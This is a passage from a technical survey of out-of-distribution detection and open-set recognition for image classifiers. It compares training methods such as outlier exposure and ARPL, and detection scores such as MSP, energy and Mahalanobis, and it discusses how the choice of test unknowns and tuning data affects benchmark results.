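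Given the correct names, the models can tell a tayra from a weasel, but this does not show that they can detect an unforeseen animal. Supplying the names turns the task into ordinary classification with 522 extra classes. Adaloglou and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier method that used the true names of the unknowns, and point out that these names are rarely available in practice.

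The best negative names also depend on the test. WordNet names work almost perfectly on the iNaturalist plants, where near siblings do badly, but near siblings do better than WordNet names on FI-ImageNet-1K. Choosing negative names therefore involves guessing what the unknowns will be, much as a benchmark's designers do when they choose images.

The names also help explain why FI-ImageNet-1K is hard. With MCM, the eight models accepted 83.1% of the close relatives of known classes and 75.6% of the other images, compared with 65.7% of ImageNet-OOD. A close relationship to the original class evidently accounts for some of the difficulty, but the less closely related images are also unusually hard.

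Adaloglou and colleagues distrust official label names, so they developed ClusterMine, which doesn't use them. It groups the known images by appearance, finds the WordNet term closest to each image, and gives each group its most common term. These terms become the known names, and the rest of WordNet becomes the negative names. With one large model, ClusterMine had an FPR@95 of 30.3% on NINCO, compared with 49.0% for MCM with the official names. ClusterMine also changes what counts as known. If enough mislabelled tayras formed their own group, "tayra" could become a known name, and the detector would then accept images that count as unknown under FI-ImageNet-1K.

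### Unknown classes that a model has already seen

A vision-language model can match a tayra to its name only if it has learned something about both. The low error rate with the correct names is therefore indirect evidence that the models' pretraining data included many of these "unknown" classes. An unknown class here is one missing from the user's list, though the model may have learned it well in pretraining.

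The same question arises for ordinary classifiers pretrained on a larger dataset. Of NINCO's 64 classes, 55 overlap with classes in the full ImageNet, so Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on that dataset helped more with those 55 than with the other nine. They saw no clear difference, though nine classes are too few to rule one out. With the Mahalanobis score, pretraining lowered a vision transformer's FPR@95 by 34 points on the overlapping classes and 25 on the others, but for ConvNeXt the reductions were 14 and 28 points.

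Familiarity with a class does not guarantee that a detector will flag it as unknown either. A vision transformer that classifies images into the full ImageNet's categories recognised 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. The Mahalanobis score accepted 98% of them as known when it was applied to a similarly pretrained network adapted to ImageNet-1K, which has no fur seal class. The adapted network may have lost the ability to distinguish fur seals from the known classes, or the score may not have used the features that distinguish them.

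The training data for many vision-language models are not public, so nobody outside the developer can check whether a model has already seen a given class. *OODBench* goes further and argues that unknowns can no longer be defined as unseen categories for these models, because their training covers an open-ended range of concepts. It instead counts an object as out of distribution if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form, reasoning that training teaches models less about such cases. This avoids having to prove that a model has never seen a class, but it means that unknowns can belong to familiar classes. For example, a chair half hidden in the corner of a photograph could count as out of distribution.

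## How the source of unknowns changes training and scoring

The choice of unknowns also affects how researchers train a detector. When the test unknowns come from another dataset, researchers are usually allowed to train on additional outside images, as long as these exclude the test unknowns. When the unknowns are held-out classes, most researchers train only on the known classes. Researchers have therefore developed different training methods for the two settings, and a method developed for one may not do well in the other's tests.

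### Training on outside images

In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, a classifier trains on its labelled images together with a second collection that stands in for unknowns. For the second collection, training rewards the network for giving every known class the same probability. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, write the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as

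L = L_known + λ L_extra

L_known is the usual cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct class. L_extra is the average over the extra images of

−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n

where n is the number of known classes. For image tasks, λ is 0.5.

Suppose the classifier of cars, trucks and buses from the first section gives an extra picture of a dog probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. The picture's contribution to L_extra is 2.40. If the network gave each class a third, the contribution would be 1.10, the lowest possible value with three classes. Training therefore makes the network less confident about the dog, which is intended to make it less confident about raccoons and bridges too.

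Vaze and colleagues note that the OOD setting permits training on extra data as examples of unknowns. This is easy to arrange in a cross-dataset test, because the classifier keeps all its classes and many other datasets can supply the extra images. The standard open-set splits make it harder because, as van den Bergh and colleagues point out, they assign every class in the dataset to either the known or the unknown group, leaving no spare classes to train on. Images from other datasets might show one of the held-out classes, which would then no longer be unknown. Relying on examples of unknowns also conflicts with the idea behind open space risk.

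Van den Bergh and colleagues describe outlier exposure, proposed in 2018 for out-of-distribution detection, as essentially equivalent to a loss that Dhamija and colleagues proposed the same year for open-set recognition. The two differ only in how they weight the extra images.

### Stand-ins made from known images

Open-set researchers can generate examples of unknowns without using outside data. Neal and colleagues train a generative adversarial network on the known classes, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. They then use it to generate "counterfactual images", which resemble the training images but belong to none of the known classes. Finally, they train a classifier on the real and generated images, using the generated ones as examples of what to reject.

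Adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL) changes how the classifier represents a class. For each known class k, it learns a reciprocal point pₖ in feature space, which stands for everything that is not in the class. An image counts as a cat if its features are far from the reciprocal point for cats. With D features, collected in the list φ, the logit for class k is

zₖ = ‖φ − pₖ‖² / D − φ · pₖ

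The logits then go through the softmax and the cross-entropy as usual. Since a network could increase the distances without limit, ARPL adds a penalty of

0.1 × max(0, ‖φ − pₖ‖² / D − ρ)

where k is the image's correct class and ρ is a limit that the network learns. The purpose is to restrict open space by keeping known images within a bounded region.

In an invented example with two features, the reciprocal point for cats is (−2, 0) and the one for dogs is (2, 0). A cat image with features (2, 0) has a logit of 16/2 + 4 = 12 for "cat" and 0 − 4 = −4 for "dog", so the classifier gives "cat" a probability close to 1. If ρ is 6, the penalty for this image is 0.1 × (16/2 − 6) = 0.2.

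A version called ARPL+CS adds "confusing samples", which a generator produces to stand in for unknown classes. Training encourages their features to lie at equal distances from all the reciprocal points. In the example, a sample at (0, 0) meets this condition. Both its logits are 2, so each class gets a probability of 50%. The detector scores an image by its greatest distance from any reciprocal point, which is 4 for the cat and 2 for the confusing sample.

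Both methods follow the rule against outside data. But a generator trained only on cats and dogs can produce only variations on them, and it makes training take much more computation. Vaze et al. and van den Bergh et al. both left ARPL+CS out of their large-scale experiments because it required too much computation.

### What the logits keep and the softmax loses

Detection scores computed from a trained classifier can be used in either tradition, since many of them require no examples of unknowns. Besides MSP, three common ones that have already come up have these formulas:

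maximum logit = max(z₁, …, zₙ)

energy = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Mahalanobis = −minₖ (φ − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μₖ)

In all three scores, a higher value means a more familiar image. In the third, μₖ is the average of the features for class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within a class and which ones vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to deviations in directions where known images vary a lot. The energy lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus log n, so these two scores often rank images similarly.

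MSP, by contrast, depends only on the differences between logits. For example, suppose a classifier of cars and trucks has two features, a and b, where a measures how vehicle-like an image is and b separates cars from trucks. The logits are a + b for "car" and a − b for "truck". Known cars have average features of (5, 1.5) and known trucks (5, −1.5), with standard deviations of 1 for a and 0.5 for b.

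| Image | Features (a, b) | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car | (5, 1.5) | 6.5, 3.5 | 95% | 6.5 | 6.55 | 0 |
| Dog | (1, 1.5) | 2.5, −0.5 | 95% | 2.5 | 2.55 | −16 |
| Strange vehicle | (5, 3.5) | 8.5, 1.5 | 99.9% | 8.5 | 8.50 | −16 |

The car and the dog have the same MSP because the two logits differ by 3 for each. Feature a raises both logits equally, so it cancels out in the softmax. The maximum logit and the energy include it, so they rank the dog as less familiar. The dog's feature vector also has a smaller magnitude, 1.8 compared with 5.2 for the car. Magnitude still affects the softmax, since halving both of the car's features would lower its MSP to 82%.

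The strange vehicle shows the opposite weakness. Its large value of b makes it look like an extreme car, so all three logit-based scores rate it as more familiar than a typical car. Only the Mahalanobis score reflects the difference between its features and those of known cars.

Wang and colleagues found that known images had larger features than unknown ones, both for CIFAR-10 and for birds, and they recommend scores that are sensitive to magnitude. This pattern may not hold for all datasets. van den Bergh and colleagues describe PostMax, which divides the logits by the feature magnitude because its developers found larger features for unknown images on large datasets. Some detectors remove magnitude altogether. For example, Lee and Kang use a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales each image's features to length 1.

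### How far better training goes

Vaze and colleagues questioned whether open-set recognition needed special training methods. They found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC across three methods (an ordinary classifier, ARPL and ARPL+CS) on the standard small benchmarks. Part of this correlation probably reflects differences between the datasets, since digits are easy both to classify and to separate from other digits, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, where every network had the same known classes, the correlation was lower, at 0.88 for the hard unknowns and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among the ResNets, which share one design, it was 0.99 and 1.00 respectively.

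Calibration is one proposed explanation for the correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to detect unknown ones. A perfectly calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. In theory, training with cross-entropy on unlimited data produces such a classifier, so a more accurate network should also be better at giving low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. However, calibration is defined on images from known classes, so this argument makes the correlation plausible but does not guarantee it. A network could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still be confident that a fox is a dog.

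Vaze and colleagues tested this in practice by improving the ordinary classifier. They kept the small network that is standard in this field but trained it for longer, with more varied distortions of the training images, a better learning-rate schedule, and label smoothing, which makes the target probabilities slightly less extreme. They applied the same improvements to Neal and colleagues' method and to ARPL+CS. The table gives AUROC, and the first column shows the earlier figures that most papers had used as their baseline.

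| Test | Earlier MSP baseline | Better training, MSP | Better training, maximum logit | Better training, generated images | Better training, ARPL+CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 88.6% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 89.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 87.2% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 90.3% | 96.7% |
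| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 62.6% | 82.5% |

On TinyImageNet, the ordinary classifier's score rose from 57.7% to 83.0%, and better training accounted for all but 0.3 points of the gain. Averaged over the six tests, better training added about 14 points, and switching from MSP to the maximum logit added less than two. ARPL+CS ended up almost level with the ordinary classifier. Training with the generated images scored lower than ordinary training with MSP in every test, though a recipe designed to improve an ordinary classifier may not suit a method that also trains on generated images.

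These results make many earlier comparisons hard to interpret. If a paper introduces a new method with its own training schedule and compares it with an old baseline figure, the schedule may account for most of the improvement. Accuracy on the known classes would help readers spot this, but Vaze and colleagues say that papers often leave it out.

Higher accuracy still does not reliably mean better detection. Wang and colleagues confirmed the positive relationship between the two on small datasets but reported an inverse one on large datasets.

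### Both traditions' methods on both kinds of test

Wang and colleagues tried each tradition's methods on the other's tests. They trained a ResNet-18 in three ways: ordinary training, ARPL+CS from open-set recognition, and outlier exposure from OOD detection, with 300,000 random images as stand-ins for unknowns. They tested each model on the six other datasets usually used as unknowns for CIFAR-10 and on four open-set benchmarks. The table shows AUROC with MSP as the score, averaged over five runs.

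| Test | Ordinary training | ARPL+CS | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six other datasets, average | 93.4% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, held-out classes | 91.8% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR+10 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR+50 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| TinyImageNet, held-out classes | 79.8% | 82.8% | 78.7% |
| Four open-set tests, average | 88.9% | 91.3% | 93.2% |

Outlier exposure had the best average on both the cross-dataset and the open-set tests, but it helped more on the cross-dataset tests, which belong to its own tradition of out-of-distribution detection. It closed 78% of the gap to a perfect AUROC there, compared with 39% on the open-set tests. On TinyImageNet it was slightly worse than ordinary training. ARPL+CS gained 2.4 points on the open-set tests and nothing on the cross-dataset tests.

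The open-set results for outlier exposure would not count under the field's usual rules, because the network was trained on extra images. That is a good reason to report them separately, but the comparison is still useful to someone choosing a method who doesn't have to follow those rules.

The link between accuracy and detection did not always hold. On the full CIFAR-10, outlier exposure greatly improved detection while lowering accuracy from 95.5% to 94.2%. ARPL+CS lowered accuracy to 91.0% but left cross-dataset AUROC almost the same as with ordinary training.

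### Outlier exposure on larger datasets

For larger tests, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks and the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They took the extra training images from either Places or YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr photographs. The table gives AUROC for the easy and hard unknown classes, with the maximum logit as the score.

| Known classes | Ordinary training, easy / hard | Outlier exposure with Places, easy / hard | Outlier exposure with YFCC15M, easy / hard |
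|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| Birds | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| Cars | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

With Places as the outlier data, outlier exposure still beat ordinary training on ImageNet, though only slightly for the hard classes. It did worse on birds, cars and aircraft. With YFCC15M, it did worse than ordinary training in every case, by as much as 16 points, so a large, varied collection is evidently not a safe default source of stand-ins for unknown inputs.

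Wang and colleagues attribute the change to how closely the extra images resemble the test unknowns. For each unknown image, they found the extra images with the most similar features and averaged the distances. The closer the extra images were to the unknowns, the better outlier exposure performed, on both small and large datasets. A second distance measure gave the same pattern. For small-scale unknowns such as Textures, the most similar training images mostly came from the extra collection, but this did not hold consistently for large-scale unknowns.

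For example, training a bird classifier with extra images of kitchens and streets can lower its confidence on rooms and streets, but if the test unknowns are other bird species, those images contain little that would help distinguish them from the known species. A high score for outlier exposure may therefore partly measure how well the researchers guessed what the test would contain. That guess is easier in the cross-dataset tradition because the same few datasets have served as unknowns for years.

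### When the extra images look like the known classes

Distance from the test unknowns does not fully explain the poor results. Van den Bergh and colleagues (2026) compared outlier exposure with a simpler method that uses the same extra images. It gives the network one additional output and trains it to assign all of those images to that output. If the images alone caused the poor results, both methods should perform poorly.

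They trained every network from scratch, on the small CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 tests and on the three ImageNet tests of Palechor and colleagues. CIFAR+10 normally has no images left over to serve as extra classes, so they took ten more classes from CIFAR-100. In the second and third ImageNet tests, the extra classes closely resemble the known ones. The table gives the area under the OSCR curve, which also counts correct classification, for two scores, MSP and GHOST. GHOST divides the largest logit by how far the image's features deviate from those typical of the predicted class.

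| Test | MSP: ordinary | MSP: additional output | MSP: outlier exposure | GHOST: ordinary | GHOST: additional output | GHOST: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 92.2% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| ImageNet, first test | 75.6% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet, second test | 64.9% | 68.5% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 72.2% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet, third test | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 77.8% |

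On CIFAR+10, the extra images gave clear gains whether they were used to train an additional output or for outlier exposure, with little difference between the two. The choice mattered on the two harder ImageNet tests. With GHOST as the score, the additional output beat ordinary training in both tests, while outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training. With MSP, outlier exposure came out ahead in the second test, so the best way to train can depend on which score is used.

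Van den Bergh and colleagues call their explanation "magnitude collapse". In their networks, each logit is proportional to the feature magnitude. The simplest way to give every known class the same probability is therefore to shrink the features towards zero, which makes all the logits equal. This is harmless if the extra images look nothing like the known classes, but if they look similar, the features of known images shrink too and the classes become harder to tell apart.

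The additional output removes this pressure. To assign an extra image to it with high confidence, the network has to give that output a clear lead over the others. With C outputs, a probability above 1 − ε is guaranteed if the lead is greater than

log((1 − ε) / ε) + log(C − 1)

With 100 outputs, a probability of 99% requires the largest logit to exceed the others by about 9.2, if the others are equal. Since the final layer's weights tend to stay small during training, the network needs fairly large features to produce this gap, for both extra and known images.

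A test with handwritten characters shows this effect. The known classes were the ten digits, the extra classes were the letters a to m, and the unknowns were the letters n to z. The digit 1 resembles "i" and "l". With ordinary training, the model accepted and correctly classified 94% to 98% of the 1s, depending on the score. With outlier exposure, this fell to between 66% and 87%, although it was at least 94% for every other digit. The model with the additional output also had trouble with the 1s, with a range of 67% to 95%. Outlier exposure did not cause a similar loss for the digit 9, which resembles "g" and "q", so resemblance does not always cause a loss.

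The overall losses on ImageNet are small, often about a point. But the loss can be much larger for the known classes that most resemble the extra images, and these may be the classes that matter most. For the mushroom app mentioned earlier, photographs of similar-looking species would be the natural choice of extra images.

This comparison is between small and large tests, and between extra images that resemble the known classes and those that do not. It does not directly compare unknowns from another dataset with held-out classes, but it does show that success on CIFAR+10, with or without outlier exposure, is weak evidence of how a larger system will perform.

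### Do rankings of scores carry over?

Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation between training methods' results on the two kinds of small test. Rankings of scores are less stable. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested 16 scores on unknowns from other datasets and on held-out classes. The table shows the AUROC of five of these scores, with each score's rank among the 16 in brackets. The known data are all ten CIFAR-10 classes in the first two columns, six CIFAR-10 classes in the third and 20 TinyImageNet classes in the fourth.

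| Score | Unknowns from SVHN | Unknowns from Textures | Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | Held-out TinyImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 94.0% (1) | 95.6% (1) | 83.0% (12) | 72.6% (12) |
| KNN, distance to the nearest training images | 92.3% (4) | 93.5% (2) | 87.4% (joint 1) | 72.7% (11) |
| MSP | 91.6% (8) | 89.1% (7) | 85.5% (5) | 71.7% (13) |
| Energy | 92.4% (3) | 88.6% (8) | 84.8% (joint 7) | 73.7% (joint 4) |
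| DICE, which ignores some of the final layer's weights | 91.1% (9) | 79.3% (14) | 83.5% (11) | 74.6% (1) |

ViM ranked first on two cross-dataset tests, SVHN and Textures, but only twelfth on both sets of held-out classes. A researcher who tested only on the held-out CIFAR-10 classes would probably not consider it, despite its results on SVHN and Textures. Its lower rank on held-out classes fits the earlier finding that ViM loses its advantage when new ImageNet classes come from the original source.

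The two held-out tests also rank the methods differently, so the source of the unknowns does not fully explain the differences in ranking. KNN was joint first on CIFAR-10 and eleventh on TinyImageNet, while DICE went from eleventh to first. Many of the scores are close together, and the tables give no measure of variation between runs, so a difference of two or three places means little. In the open-set results, energy, ASH and another method, SCALE, have identical figures in every column. Either ASH and SCALE changed nothing in these networks or something went wrong, so these results are of little use for judging those two methods.

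Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. Averaged over several cross-dataset tests, MSP then scored 87.8%, compared with 86.6% for the maximum logit and 83.5% for the energy. On the open-set tests, MSP had the lowest average, at 89.1%, compared with 90.7% for the maximum logit and 90.6% for the energy. Without Mixup, the maximum logit and the energy had both beaten MSP on both kinds of test. Any claim that one score is better than another therefore needs to specify the training method as well as the unknowns.

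### Tuning without unknown images

Many scores have settings, and researchers often use unknown images to choose them. Lee and Kang mention an early version of the Mahalanobis detector that combined distances from several layers of the network. It used images from each unknown dataset to weight the layers, so each of these datasets had its own set of weights.

Newer papers such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follow OpenOOD's stricter practice of tuning on separate images from other classes. This still requires access to suitable unknown images.

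Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, showed that the choice of tuning images can matter a great deal. When they tuned several detectors on different datasets from OpenOOD, the error rates varied enough to change which detector ranked first. Their solution borrows the main idea of open-set recognition:

- Remove some of the known classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the rest.
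- Treat the removed classes as unknowns, and repeat the procedure with other random choices.
- Choose the settings that detect the removed classes best on average across all the copies.
- Use those settings with the original network, which was trained on every class.

The CIFAR-10 experiments removed between one and five classes, with ten random choices for each number, and so required 50 extra networks. The ImageNet-1K experiments required 30. If too few classes are removed, the tuning covers few kinds of unknown, but if too many are removed, the extra networks differ too much from the original.

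The table compares this procedure with tuning on OpenOOD's usual images, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. VRA and PLF are related to ReAct but more flexible, with three and seven settings respectively. The other detectors have one each.

| Detector | Near OOD, usual tuning | Near OOD, removed classes | Far OOD, usual tuning | Far OOD, removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
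| ASH | 78.2% | 78.2% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 71.5% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| VRA | 77.8% | 75.3% | 94.9% | 91.9% |
| PLF | 76.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% | 91.9% |

Four of the five detectors did as well as before or slightly better on near unknowns, but all five did worse on far unknowns, by up to 3.4 points. This is roughly as expected, since classes removed from ImageNet resemble the near unknowns much more than they resemble patterns in Textures. Some of the drop may also come from no longer tuning on OpenImage-O, which gave an unfair advantage because it is one of the three far datasets, though the averages do not show how much.

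Mondal and colleagues also tried two less demanding substitutes for removed classes: random noise, and known images with tiny changes designed to mislead the classifier. For PLF on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC over six unknown datasets was 68% after tuning on noise, 80% with the altered images and 81% with removed classes. For KNN, it was 81.5% with noise and 81.6% with removed classes. PLF has seven settings, which tuning can fit to noise in ways that don't help with real images, and KNN's single setting leaves little room for this. Lee and Kang, who used real unknown images for fitting in their hold-out experiments, likewise found that fitting a single constant was much safer than fitting more of them.

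Artificial unknowns can be good enough for tuning a simple detector. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a score with one main setting and chooses its value using synthetic unknowns made from known data. Real unknown datasets would have given a close value and similar performance. Setting the value to about a fifth of the number of known classes also worked well, since the best value was near that for both 100 and 1,000 classes. Gursoy and Mansard instead set their detector's constants using only known images, at most 5,000 of them, so no choice of unknowns can influence the tuning.

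The table shows the usual practice for each source of unknowns. Some papers depart from it, and semantic-shift tests have no settled rule about extra training images.

| Source of the test unknowns | Images used in training | Images used for tuning | Cues that a detector can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out classes of the same dataset | Known classes, sometimes with generated stand-ins; a few tests add separate classes to reject | Known images, or known classes removed for the purpose | The new class and whatever comes with it, such as its usual background |
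| A different dataset | Every class of the known dataset, often with outside images | Known images and a separate set of unknowns with other classes | The new class, and also image size, processing and how the pictures were selected |
| New classes chosen to limit other differences | Every known class; outside images only if they exclude the test classes | Known images, or unknowns from classes outside the test | Mainly the new class, with some remaining differences in background and selection |
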